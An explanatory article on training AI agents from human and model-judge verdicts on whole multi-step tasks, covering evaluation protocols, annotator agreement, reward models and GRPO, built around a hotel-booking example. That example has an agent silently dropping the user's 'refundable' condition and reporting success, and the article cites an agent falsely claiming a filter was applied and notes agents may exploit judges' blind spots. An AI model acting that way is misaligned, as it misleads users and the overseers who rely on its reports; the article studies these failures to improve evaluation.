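# Human feedback on the outcomes of multi-step agent tasks, and training agents' decision policies from it

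## From rating single replies to rating whole tasks

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as calling tools, clicking, editing files and sending messages. Most current agents run on a large language model, which reads what has happened so far and writes the next action. One way to train such an agent is to let it attempt a task, ask a person whether the attempt achieved what the user wanted, and adjust the model so that attempts people approve of become more likely. This method comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to shape chatbots' answers. In RLHF, people usually judge one reply to one prompt. An agent's attempt can take hundreds of steps, and a person who judges the outcome gives one rating for all of them.

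### The hotel task

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a refundable hotel room near a conference venue, below a set price per night, and to put the stay in the calendar. The agent takes eight steps:

1. It searches a booking site for hotels near the venue on the right dates.
2. It sets two filters, the price limit and "refundable".
3. The site returns no match. The agent removes the "refundable" filter and searches again, without asking the user or mentioning the change.
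4. It opens one of the hotels that now appear.
5. It picks a room under the price limit.
6. It enters the user's details and pays.
7. It adds the stay to the calendar.
8. It returns to the booking page, which shows a confirmed reservation, and reports that the task is done.

The room is close to the venue, cheap enough and in the calendar, but the user cannot get the money back.

The full record of the attempt, with every observation and action in order, is a *trajectory*. Its *horizon* is the number of steps, here eight. The *policy* is the rule that chooses the next action from what the agent has seen so far. It usually assigns a probability to each possible action, so the same policy may drop the filter on one attempt and ask the user on the next. Training shifts those probabilities using the *reward*, a number that scores the agent's behaviour.

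Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates these terms with a thermostat. The thermostat observes the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and earns a reward of +1 at every step on which the room is within two degrees of 70°F. Because it gets a score at every step, it can soon learn by trial and error when to switch the heater. The hotel agent gets only one verdict, from a person who looks once, at the end. This is *outcome-level feedback*, which is a single judgement, score or comparison for a whole trajectory. The alternative, *process feedback*, consists of judgements on individual steps.

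An evaluator who sees only the last screen of the hotel task may wrongly pass an attempt because the screen doesn't show the cancellation terms. An evaluator who does notice that the room is non-refundable can mark the attempt as a failure, but still can't tell where the agent went wrong. It may never have set the filter, or it may have misread the hotel's page. *The Observability Gap* (2026) examines this second problem in a system where a coding agent wrote programs that drew scenes and a human evaluator saw only the drawings. Even when the evaluator judged a drawing accurately, the drawing might not reveal the fault in the code. The paper argues that such feedback is "structurally under-informative for diagnosis" as well as noisy.

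### One prompt, one reply

RLHF for chatbots has three stages, an approach Lambert traces to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of continuing the text. People then compare replies to the same prompt, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their preferences by giving each reply a single score. In the last stage, the language model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

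In the training environment described in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the model responds to a random customer prompt, the reward model produces a reward for the response, and the episode ends. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where each pull gives one payout and doesn't affect the next. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a "degenerate" decision process with a horizon of 1, meaning a single step.

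RLHF on single replies already deals with sequences in a narrow sense, since a language model writes a reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the reward arrives only after the last token. But no environment responds between tokens, so each new situation is just the old text plus the token the model has written. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts this as the main appeal of treating the whole reply as one action, because the learner has no dynamics to explore. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, saying that a true multi-turn method has to cope with text that somebody else writes between the agent's turns and that the agent does not control.

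### When early steps shape later ones

The standard formula for the probability of a trajectory, which Lambert gives, makes the difference visible:

$$\Pr(\text{trajectory}) = q(x_1) \prod_{k=1}^{H} \big[\, \pi(u_k \mid x_k) \cdot e(x_{k+1} \mid x_k, u_k) \,\big]$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, $q(x_1)$ the probability of the starting situation, $\pi(u_k \mid x_k)$ the probability that the policy picks action $u_k$ in situation $x_k$, and $e(x_{k+1} \mid x_k, u_k)$ the probability that the environment then moves to situation $x_{k+1}$. For a chatbot under ordinary RLHF, $H$ is 1 and the product reduces to the probability of drawing the prompt times the probability of writing the reply. For the hotel agent, it has eight factors from the policy and eight from the environment. Training can change only the policy's factors, but the verdict on a single trajectory also depends on the environment's,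 including hotel availability. If the site had listed one suitable refundable room that day, the same policy would have completed step 3 and earned full approval.

The formula also shows how a mistake affects later steps, since each new situation depends on the previous action. After step 3 the agent chooses from a list in which no room meets all of the user's conditions, so it can carry out steps 4 to 7 correctly and still fail. It could go back and ask until it pays at step 6, but after that it is usually too late. In RLHF training, a bad chatbot reply doesn't affect the next prompt, because that prompt comes from a dataset.

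Actions also change what the agent can find out. In *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of extended interactions with language models, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) count a task as truly interactive only if the model's response affects what it will observe later. The quality of a turn therefore includes how it shapes later turns. For example, a question at step 3 might have revealed that the user would gladly pay a little more for a refundable room, which the agent couldn't have learned from the booking site.

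Lang and colleagues think it would do damage to keep rating single replies by treating each step of a task as its own prompt and reply and asking raters which of two actions is better at that point. Their reason is that the quality of an action can depend heavily on what comes after it. A seller who opens with a very high price may look clumsy at that moment but turn out to have been following a good strategy. Their other example is close to the hotel task. Answering a user directly is usually right, but a chatbot that lacks information may do better to ask for details. A rater can hardly tell which is better without seeing what the user says back and what the chatbot then does with it.

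An experiment on simulated tutoring, in which a teacher agent guides a student through a topic, supports the argument. Agents that learned from preferences between full conversations did better than agents trained with single-turn methods. In a second environment, where the agent sells cars, learning from whole-conversation preferences led to about the same performance as learning directly from a numerical reward, although a preference carries less information. I would be cautious about applying these results to human raters, since the tutoring preferences followed a written definition of effective learning and nobody had to review hundreds of steps. The results do support the narrower point that step-by-step ratings can miss things that are visible in the full conversation.

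### Whole trajectories, then clips, then whole tasks again

Researchers collected human feedback on whole trajectories before they collected it on single replies. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by swarm robotics, where an expert can neither write down a reward for each robot nor demonstrate the right behaviour, but can often say which of two behaviours is better. The agent demonstrated a trajectory, and the expert ranked it against the best one so far, which gave the agent one bit of information. The agent then revised its estimate of the expert's preferences before choosing what to demonstrate next.

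They tested this on two standard problems, getting a car up a mountain and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient over twelve months. On both, the method needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, a rival approach that starts from an expert's demonstration. No human expert took part in these tests. A fixed rule did the ranking purely by outcome, and in the cancer problem it favoured the treatment that ended with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity.

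Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, allowed for a judge who makes mistakes. They tested their method on simulated problems and on a Nao humanoid robot, which had to reach a target position such as a raised hand. Learning to do this took 10 rounds of feedback when the robot's world had 13 possible states and 24 rounds when it had 20. They also identified a weakness in the method's predecessor, which is that an expert who has to watch long demonstrations is more likely to rank them wrongly.

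Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the same basic approach to Atari games and simulated robots. Agents there can need thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to review in full. So the researchers cut the trajectories into clips one to two seconds long and asked people which of two clips they preferred. People took three to five seconds on average to answer. With 700 such comparisons, the simulated robots nearly matched agents that had access to the true reward. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

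Christiano and colleagues estimated that comparing whole trajectories instead of short clips would have taken about ten times more human time per comparison. In a later version of the paper, they reported gathering about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group for less than ten times the human time. Both figures are rough, because a rule supplied the rankings in Akrour's 2012 work and there were no human hours to count, but whole trajectories almost certainly take longer to compare than short clips.

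Raters needed a while to understand what they were looking at, even in short clips. Longer clips were more helpful per comparison but less helpful per frame. Christiano and colleagues chose roughly the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length. In the game Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

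More fundamentally, clips work when good behaviour looks good from moment to moment. The 2017 method assumes that a person's preference between two clips depends on the rewards inside them. This is reasonable for a running robot, because a second and a half is long enough to show it running. The assumption fails in the hotel task, where a clip of steps 6 to 8 shows a payment, a calendar entry and a report, all done competently. Even step 3 looks harmless to anyone who has not read the user's request.

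The dilemma went away for a time when researchers applied RLHF to language models, from 2019 onwards. A chatbot reply is complete in itself and usually short enough for a rater to read in full, so people could judge the whole attempt with little effort. Agents built on language models brought the dilemma back. *Agent-R1* (2025), a framework for training these agents, notes that RLHF was developed around single responses and that a trajectory is no longer naturally one growing response. It therefore treats each round of observation, action and environment update as a separate step.

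The user still cares about the whole task. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) collects human judgements of agents operating a computer over hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals, where the path the agent has already taken affects how one should judge the next step. Because human evaluation at this scale is expensive, many projects use a *model judge*, a language model that gives the verdict in a person's place. *AgentHorizon* (2026) studies such judges on complete computer-use trajectories and notes that when a judge selects the training examples, its mistakes remove good attempts and let in bad ones. If the judge passes the hotel attempt, for example, the agent is trained to drop filters.

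### Asking or going on

At most steps of the hotel task, the agent chooses only detailed actions, such as which hotel to open or which field to fill in. At step 3 it also chooses whether to go on or to stop and ask. A *meta-policy* decides how to proceed (act, ask, delegate, change plan, stop) and leaves the detailed actions to other policies or to the same model. It need not be separate software, since a single language model that can write either a click or a question to the user does both jobs. In the hotel task, the agent handled the detailed actions well but chose badly between asking and going on, and a verdict of "failed" lowers the score of both.

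Papers use "meta-policy" in several senses. The sense in *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) is closest to the one above. A controller picks a "meta-action", such as asking the user, searching or making a reversible change, and an unchanged agent model carries it out. In *History Matters* (2026), the meta-policy decides whether to use a given pretrained policy or delegate to another agent, and stronger agents cost more to run. In *Learning to Deliberate* (2025), several agents discuss a problem, and each agent's meta-policy chooses whether to keep its answer, refine it or concede to a peer.

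An older usage comes from hierarchical reinforcement learning. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) calls a policy "meta" because it selects among options, which are ready-made courses of action, instead of elementary actions. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) uses the word in much the same way. In this usage, the options need not include asking a person. Two other uses are less closely related. The "meta-policy memory" of *Meta-Policy Reflexion* (2025) stores reusable rules from past attempts and guides a model without any training. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization* (2018), a meta-policy is one that can adapt quickly when the dynamics of its environment change.

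## How people judge whether an agent achieved the goal

An evaluator's verdict on an agent's attempt depends on what they can see, what question they are asked, and whether they are the person who wanted the task done.

### The user and the hired annotator

The person who asked for the hotel room knows whether "refundable" was essential or just a preference, and how far from the venue still counts as near. A hired annotator has to infer this from the wording of the request. But checking the booking is the annotator's job, while a user may only glance at the confirmation and not discover the cancellation terms until they try to cancel. Developers can also infer a user's verdict from what the user does next, such as redoing the task by hand.

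In most research on agents, the "user" is a line of text in a dataset, so annotators cannot ask what the user wanted. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a set of data-analysis tasks. One task was to compute summary statistics on purchases, with no instruction about rounding. The agent calculated the right figures and rounded them to two decimal places. The answer key had more than ten, so the automatic check marked the attempt as a failure, though most users would probably have been happy with it.

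Researchers can reduce the guesswork by writing down in advance what counts as success. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that use apps on a simulated phone. A language model drafted each task and the changes a successful agent should make to the phone's data. Experts then reviewed 300 drafts that had passed an automatic quality filter, correcting about 50 and discarding 42. Written criteria make verdicts easier to reproduce, but the verdicts then cover only what somebody thought to write down.

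### What the evaluator sees

In *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six researchers with experience of web agents reviewed 1,302 attempts at 351 tasks, ranging from online shopping to updating schedules in office software. The attempts came from agents built on four language models. For each attempt, an annotator read the user's goal and then went through the steps in order, looking at a screenshot, the agent's action and the reasoning the agent had written before acting. If the screenshots left something unclear, the annotator could open the web environment or look at the accessibility tree, a text version of the page that lists its buttons, fields and other elements.

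In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a similar tool for Android phones. Their nine annotators, all graduate students, labelled 931 attempts in 59 apps. The annotators could play an attempt as a video for an overview, then step through it with screenshots from before and after each action.

The evaluators in the study by Ma and colleagues also had a list of what the agent had changed in the phone's database. They compared these changes with the expected ones, traced each difference back through the record to its cause, and decided whether it broke the task's criteria. The list helps most when the screen looks right but the stored data are wrong.

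Evaluators usually also see the agent's own account of its work, which can mislead them. Lù and colleagues describe an office task in which the user wanted the agent to apply a search filter. After failing several times, the agent wrote that it had succeeded, although no filter was in place. A model judge that read the agent's reasoning repeated the claim and passed the attempt. To prevent such errors, Ma and colleagues tell their model judge to trust tool output and the database state, but not what the agent says it has done.

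### What the evaluator is asked

Lù and colleagues asked their annotators three yes-or-no questions: whether the actions achieved the goal, whether the agent did anything unnecessary that could have unintended side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress. The answers can vary independently. An agent that buys the right product and several irrelevant ones has caused a side effect, though it may have achieved the goal. An agent that repeatedly clicks a disabled button before finding another route wastes steps but may still succeed.

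Wang and colleagues' form also asked people whether the task was achievable and how efficiently the agent had worked, but their comparison of judges uses only the success label. Their instructions for model judges settle some cases on which people might otherwise differ. An agent still passes if it makes a mistake and corrects it. It also passes if it continues after completing the task, unless it undoes the result.

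A single pass-or-fail verdict can bundle several requirements. An attempt passes under the protocol of Ma and colleagues only if it meets five:

- The agent carried out the main action.
- It got every detail right, such as names, dates and amounts.
- It used its tools properly.
- It caused no side effects.
- The information it extracted was accurate.

They also score, from 0 to 1, how closely the final data match the expected result. An attempt can score high on this measure even when the user would reject the result. Of the attempts that scored at least 0.8, 52% of GPT-5.4's and 48% of Claude 4.5 Opus's failed the five-part test. The agents had usually carried out the main action but had missed an instruction, misread some information or changed something they should have left alone. The pass-or-fail verdicts came from a model judge that was stricter than human experts, so people might have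 failed somewhat fewer attempts.

Evaluators can instead say which of two attempts is better, as in the early robotics work described above. They then don't have to decide where the line between success and failure lies. But if both attempts book a non-refundable room, the evaluator can still prefer the one closer to the venue, and the comparison doesn't record that both failed.

### The hotel booking under each protocol

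The table applies these protocols to the hotel attempt, in which the agent dropped the "refundable" filter at step 3 and never mentioned it.

| What the evaluator checks | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | Pass | The page confirms a reservation and doesn't show the cancellation terms. |
| The agent's report | Pass | The report says that the task is done. |
| Every step, against the request | Fail | Step 3 shows the agent removing a filter that the user had asked for. |
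| Changes in stored data, against written criteria | Fail, under two conditions | The booking record must include the cancellation terms, and the criteria must mention them. |
| Degree of progress | High score | The location, price and calendar entry are all correct. |
| Side effects | Probably none | The agent made one booking, and the user had asked for one. |
| Wasted steps | None | Every action moved the booking forward. |
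| Comparison with another attempt | Depends on the other attempt | The booking would probably beat an attempt that reserved nothing. |

Only two of the eight checks are likely to catch the error. Going through every step shows where the agent went wrong, as long as the evaluator remembers the request while watching a routine search. Checking the stored data shows that the agent booked the wrong kind of room, but not how that happened. An evaluator who has both the steps and the data can start from the wrong entry and work backwards, as the experts in the phone study did.

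### How far annotators agree

In all three studies, pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on success in almost nine out of ten cases. Lù and colleagues had a second annotator label one agent's attempts on one of their five sets of tasks and found 89.3% agreement. Wang and colleagues had two to four people label every attempt independently, and pairs agreed 88.4% of the time on average. In the study by Ma and colleagues, three experts labelled the same 100 attempts without knowing the model judge's verdicts, and pairs of them agreed 89.3% of the time.

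Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two annotators, corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each gave passes at random at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts in the phone study passed 44% of the attempts by majority vote, so $p_e$ is about $0.44^2 + 0.56^2 = 0.51$. With $p_o$ at 0.893, kappa is 0.78, the value Ma and colleagues report. The same rough calculation gives about 0.77 for the Android study and 0.78 for the web study.

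Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly every case gets the same label. Ma and colleagues used a language model to play the user in their tasks, and had one human annotator and one model judge rate whether it behaved plausibly. The two agreed on 77 of 100 attempts. But the human rated 90 plausible and the judge 79, so they would have agreed on about 73 by chance, and kappa was only 0.14.

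When annotators disagreed, Lù et al. and Wang et al. had them discuss the case until they agreed on a label, while Ma et al. took a majority vote. Discussion lets one annotator point out a detail another missed, although it may also favour whoever argues more confidently. Voting keeps the verdicts independent, but two people who missed the same detail will outvote the one who saw it. With either method, the final label usually doesn't show the dispute, so an agent that learns from these labels gets the same reward for a clear success as for one that divided the annotators.

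The agreement figures probably reflect fairly good conditions for judging. The annotators either worked on agents or were graduate students who knew Android well, and they had detailed records. Agreement could be lower among ordinary users or on tasks that take hundreds of steps. High agreement also doesn't prove that the annotators understood what the user wanted, since they may all have misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

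### Scores given while the agent works

Some researchers ask people to score an agent continuously as they watch it, which produces far more feedback than one verdict at the end. These scores can be very inconsistent. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined data from an earlier study in which 50 people watched agents learn three simple games: bowling, finding treasure, and hide and seek. Each person gave scores between −1 and 1 for five or ten minutes per game. Ji and Chen used an image model to group short stretches of play that looked alike and checked whether they had earned similar scores. In the treasure and hide-and-seek games, they often had not. The inconsistency was less obvious in bowling, where attempts are shorter and the picture changes less.

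Ji and Chen suggest that people raise their standards as the agent improves. Early on, they may reward an agent for exploring, and later score the same behaviour lower because they expect it to head for the target. This is plausible, but tiredness or lapses of attention could also explain the plots. Two stretches of play can also look alike to an image model but deserve different scores because of what happened just before them.

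To correct for this, they rely more on comparisons between neighbouring scores than on the scores themselves. They take ten consecutive scores, which cover about five seconds, and assume that the person's standard stayed roughly constant. Ten scores give 45 pairs. In each pair, the stretch with the higher score counts as preferred, but a difference of less than 5% of the scale counts as a tie. They train a separate reward model on each person's comparisons and combine the models' outputs by voting, so that one erratic evaluator has less influence. Agents trained on the pooled preferences did better than agents trained on a model of the raw scores. In the harder games, they also did better than agents trained on a reward designed by experts.

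Comparing neighbouring moments helps when an evaluator's standards shift, but it can't supply information the evaluator lacked. A person scoring the hotel agent live would have only a few seconds after step 3 to notice the missing filter. If they missed it and gave that step a good score, comparing the step with those around it would not reveal the mistake.

### Checking by fixed rules

Expert review is slow, so most agent benchmarks use a program to check the result. Precision and recall measure how well the program's verdicts match people's. *Precision* is the share of attempts the program passes that people also judge successful. *Recall* is the share of attempts people judge successful that the program also passes.

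The official rules for judging success on the web tasks studied by Lù and colleagues had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so they rejected almost half of the attempts that experts judged successful. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park failed because the rule accepted only the park's name.

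Such errors can change which agent looks best. The table shows the percentage of attempts on WebArena, one of the five sets of tasks, that passed according to the experts, the official rules and a model judge based on GPT-4o.

| Agent | Experts | Official rules | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 30.8 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 25.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 29.5 | 52.6 |
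| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 27.6 |

The rules underestimated every agent's success, and the model judge overestimated it. Both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher.

Rules do much better when they inspect the state of the system instead of matching text. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks checked this way, Wang and colleagues found that the rules had a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 87.2% against human labels. But someone has to write a check for each task, and for the hotel task they would also have to think to test the cancellation terms.

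### Model judges in place of people

A model judge needs no custom rule for each task, but it makes mistakes. Lù and colleagues tested 12 model judges in 2025 and none reached 70% precision, meaning that more than 30% of the attempts each judge marked as successful were failures. In one case, the user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart, told the user it had found it, and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought the cereal.

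Newer judges are more accurate, but their accuracy depends on the model and the method. Wang and colleagues combined six judging methods with five language models and compared the 30 resulting judges with the human labels on their phone tasks. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. A simple method that showed the model up to 48 screenshots did as well as more elaborate ones. When the judge saw only the last screenshot, its accuracy fell by between 2.4 and 7 percentage points, depending on the model. This drop is perhaps smaller than the hotel example suggests, presumably because the final screen is enough to show whether many phone tasks succeeded.

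Judges also differ in whether they tend to reject successes or accept failures. Wang and colleagues looked at attempts that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the underlying model, the judges had rejected a success in 30 of 48 such attempts, often because they relied on the last screen and missed that the agent had finished earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL, they had accepted a failure in 71 of 78, mainly because of partly completed tasks and overlooked conditions, such as a request for the *nearest* car park. The hotel attempt contains an error of this kind.

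Developers can partly control how strict the verdict is by combining judges. With GPT-5-mini as the model, counting an attempt as successful when at least three of the six methods passed it gave a precision of 90.0% and a recall of 93.3%. Requiring five passes raised precision to 95.1% but cut recall to 67.4%, so about a third of the real successes were rejected.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the judge that Ma and colleagues chose, tends to be strict. It passed only two of the 56 attempts that the majority of the three experts failed, but rejected 12 of the 44 that they passed. Its overall agreement with the majority was 86%, close to the 89% agreement between pairs of experts. Because the experts worked from the same instructions, criteria and data as the judge, this result shows that the judge can apply a written standard almost as well as a person can. It doesn't show whether the standard captures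 what a user would want.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) used 292 of the web attempts labelled by Lù's group to test four judges that write out their verdicts: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.6 with and without extended reasoning. Their precision on success was between 77% and 89%, well above that of the 2025 judges, but their recall was only 35% to 65%. The comparison with the 2025 judges is loose, because Subramanian used a subset of the attempts and gave the judges different material. The newer judges may be better, or they may be stricter about what they count as success.

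For the other two questions, Subramanian reports the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. The four judges scored between 84% and 90% at detecting agents that kept repeating the same actions, but only 27% to 34% at detecting side effects. Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", cheaper systems that return probabilities for fixed questions without writing any text. The best of them distinguished successes from failures about as well as Opus 5.5, but the decision models also did poorly on side effects, scoring between 6.5% and 35.3%.

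The weakness appeared again in 2025, when no judge tested by Lù and colleagues had a precision above about 14% on side effects. The exact numbers are uncertain. Only 19 of Subramanian's 292 attempts had a side effect, so a few cases either way would change the scores a lot. The judges saw no screenshots and only the final page in any detail, and a side effect may have happened on an earlier one. Lù's group reported agreement between annotators only for success, and people may disagree about side effects too, since they have to decide what the user would have minded. Until there is better evidence, developers have little reason to rely on a model judge to notice unwanted extra actions.

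Wang and colleagues also trained copies of the same phone agent with four sources of reward and tested them on AndroidWorld's easier tasks. The copy trained on the rule-based checker reached a success rate of 54.6%. The copy trained on a GPT-5-mini judge, which was 92.2% accurate on these tasks, reached 45.4%. Copies trained on two judges with 88.8% accuracy, based on GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL, reached 42.6% and 39.9%. Agents trained on more accurate rewards succeeded more often, though the checker's lead is probably inflated because the same checker graded the final test. The experiment covers only one agent and one set of tasks, but it suggests that a few points of judge accuracy matter, particularly because an agent in training can learn to exploit whatever its judge overlooks.

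### People checking the judges' criticisms

A model judge can also criticise individual steps, so that a human annotator only has to confirm or reject each criticism. Pisupati and colleagues had model judges go through customer-service and data-analysis attempts, flag each step that seemed wrong and explain why. Three professional data scientists then reviewed the criticisms, marking each as "spot on", as right about the location but poorly reasoned, or as something the judge should not have flagged. On a trial batch of 15 attempts that all three reviewed, their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. After that, one person reviewed each attempt.

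The annotators judged about half of the criticisms (555 of 1,131) fully correct. Another quarter identified a real error but explained it badly, and the last quarter were of steps that were fine. The share of unjustified criticisms from the open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 41% with little reasoning to 16% with a lot. Even then, only 58% of its criticisms were right about both the step and the reason. A developer who used them unchecked as feedback on single steps would often penalise a faulty step for a reason that was wrong.

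Reviewing an attempt in this way took about 20 minutes for customer service and 30 for data analysis. For comparison, Pisupati and colleagues cite an estimate of about two hours for annotating an agent's work on a software-engineering task from scratch. The reviews took less time partly because annotators looked only at steps that a judge had flagged, so the study measures false alarms but not missed errors. In the hotel attempt, for example, a judge would have enough information to flag step 3, since the record by then includes both the request and the removed filter. But if it flagged no steps, no annotator would review the attempt.

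## Turning verdicts into a policy update

Training has to turn a verdict such as "failed" into many small changes in the probabilities of the agent's actions. Some developers first train a reward model on the verdicts and then train the agent on the reward model's scores. Others train the agent directly on the verdicts.

### Scoring trajectories with a reward model

An agent in training makes far more attempts than people can judge, so a reward model scores the rest. When the feedback consists of comparisons, developers usually link scores to preferences with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that an evaluator prefers trajectory A to trajectory B:

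$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Here $R$ is a trajectory's score, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Suppose attempt A books a refundable hotel room and scores 2, while attempt B books a non-refundable one and scores 1. The model predicts that an evaluator will prefer A with probability $\sigma(2 - 1)$, or about 0.73. If the scores differed by 3, the probability would be about 0.95.

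Training adjusts the scores to make the evaluators' choices more likely. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the evaluator's choice, here 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Only the difference between scores matters, so 102 and 101 would fit just as well as 2 and 1. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the scores to average zero before training their agents. They also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people respond at random 10% of the time. This lowers the predicted probability of choosing A from 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps it below 0.95 however large the gap in scores.

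$R$ can be one score for the whole trajectory or a sum of step scores, $R = \sum_k r(x_k, u_k)$, the form Christiano's group used. Even with a sum, a comparison constrains only the totals. Attempt B's total of 1 could be 0.125 for each of its eight steps, 1 for the payment and 0 for everything else, or 3 for the payment and −2 for removing the "refundable" filter. All three predict the same preference, but only the last identifies the mistake. Further comparisons help if they include attempts that differ in only one step.

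The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that preferences are consistent enough to fit on a single scale. An evaluator might prefer A to B for its price, B to C for its location and C to A for its cancellation terms, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

If evaluators give pass-or-fail verdicts instead of comparisons, the verdict can serve as the reward, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) does this with a model judge that takes the last five screenshots and returns a success label and a progress score. Only the label counts as reward. In the eight-step hotel attempt, the judge's input would cover steps 4 to 8, so it would not include the agent removing the filter at step 3.

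### The policy gradient

A reward says how good an attempt was, but not how to change the model. The standard answer is the policy gradient, which makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ A \sum_{k=1}^{H} \nabla \log \pi(u_k \mid x_k) \Big]$$

$J$ is the average reward, which training is meant to raise. Moving the model's parameters in the direction $\nabla \log \pi(u_k \mid x_k)$ makes action $u_k$ more likely in situation $x_k$. The *advantage* $A$ is the attempt's reward minus a baseline, usually an estimate of the policy's average reward on the task. The formula doesn't include the environment's probabilities because the model's parameters don't affect them.

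When the only reward comes at the end, every step in the sum has the same multiplier. With a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no baseline, failed attempts would have a multiplier of 0 and the agent would learn only from successes. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline gives failures a negative multiplier.

A common way to estimate the baseline is to train a second network that predicts the reward from each situation. This network takes memory and can be inaccurate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

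$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ the average reward of all the attempts in the group and $s$ the standard deviation of those rewards.

### Four attempts at the hotel task

Suppose the agent tries the hotel task four times. All four attempts begin with the same search and filters, which return no match. In the first attempt, the agent asks the user, who agrees to pay a little more for a refundable room. In the other three, it drops the filter and books a non-refundable room. An evaluator who reviews every step gives verdicts of 1, 0, 0 and 0.

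The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. The successful attempt has an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73$, and each failure has an advantage of $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58$. These figures use the population standard deviation, as *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) does. Software that uses the sample standard deviation would give +1.5 and −0.5.

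GRPO then applies each advantage to every token the agent wrote in that attempt. The question to the user gets +1.73, but so does any wasted click in the same attempt. In the failed attempts, the correct calendar entry and the decision to drop the filter both get −0.58. Training software usually leaves out text returned by tools and websites, as *VerlTool* (2025) explains, because the agent didn't write it and training on it can make learning unstable.

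If step 3 is simplified to a choice between two actions, with a 25% chance of asking and a 75% chance of dropping the filter, one policy-gradient update averaged over the four attempts, with a step size of 0.5, raises the chance of asking to about 34%. Real updates are much smaller and spread over billions of parameters, but they work in the same direction. The opening search is identical in all four attempts, so it gets one push of +1.73 and three of −0.58, which cancel out if the attempts are equally long.

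Wrong verdicts change the update. If the evaluator wrongly passes one of the non-refundable bookings, the verdicts are 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then rewards one bad booking as strongly as the good one, and the same update raises the chance of asking to only 30%. An evaluator who sees only the final confirmation page would probably pass all four attempts, which would make every advantage zero. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) notes that a group with identical rewards provides no signal.

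Some scoring errors do cancel out. *Mobile-R1* (2025) trained a phone agent on scores from 0 to 4 that GPT-4o gave to whole trajectories. When three people rescored 30 of them, their majority score matched GPT-4o's in 21 cases and differed by one level in the other nine. The paper argues that such errors matter little because subtracting the group mean partly removes them. This works if the judge scores every attempt too high by the same amount, but not if it misses a particular kind of mistake. Thirty trajectories are also too few to show how often GPT-4o misses such mistakes.

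### Limits on each update

GRPO discourages large changes to the model, which a few lucky attempts could otherwise cause. For each token, it compares the token's probability under the updated model with the probability when the agent made the attempt. Once a token with a positive advantage has become, say, 20% more likely, further increases don't improve the training objective until the agent makes new attempts. Like ordinary RLHF, GRPO also penalises drift from a reference model, usually the starting one.

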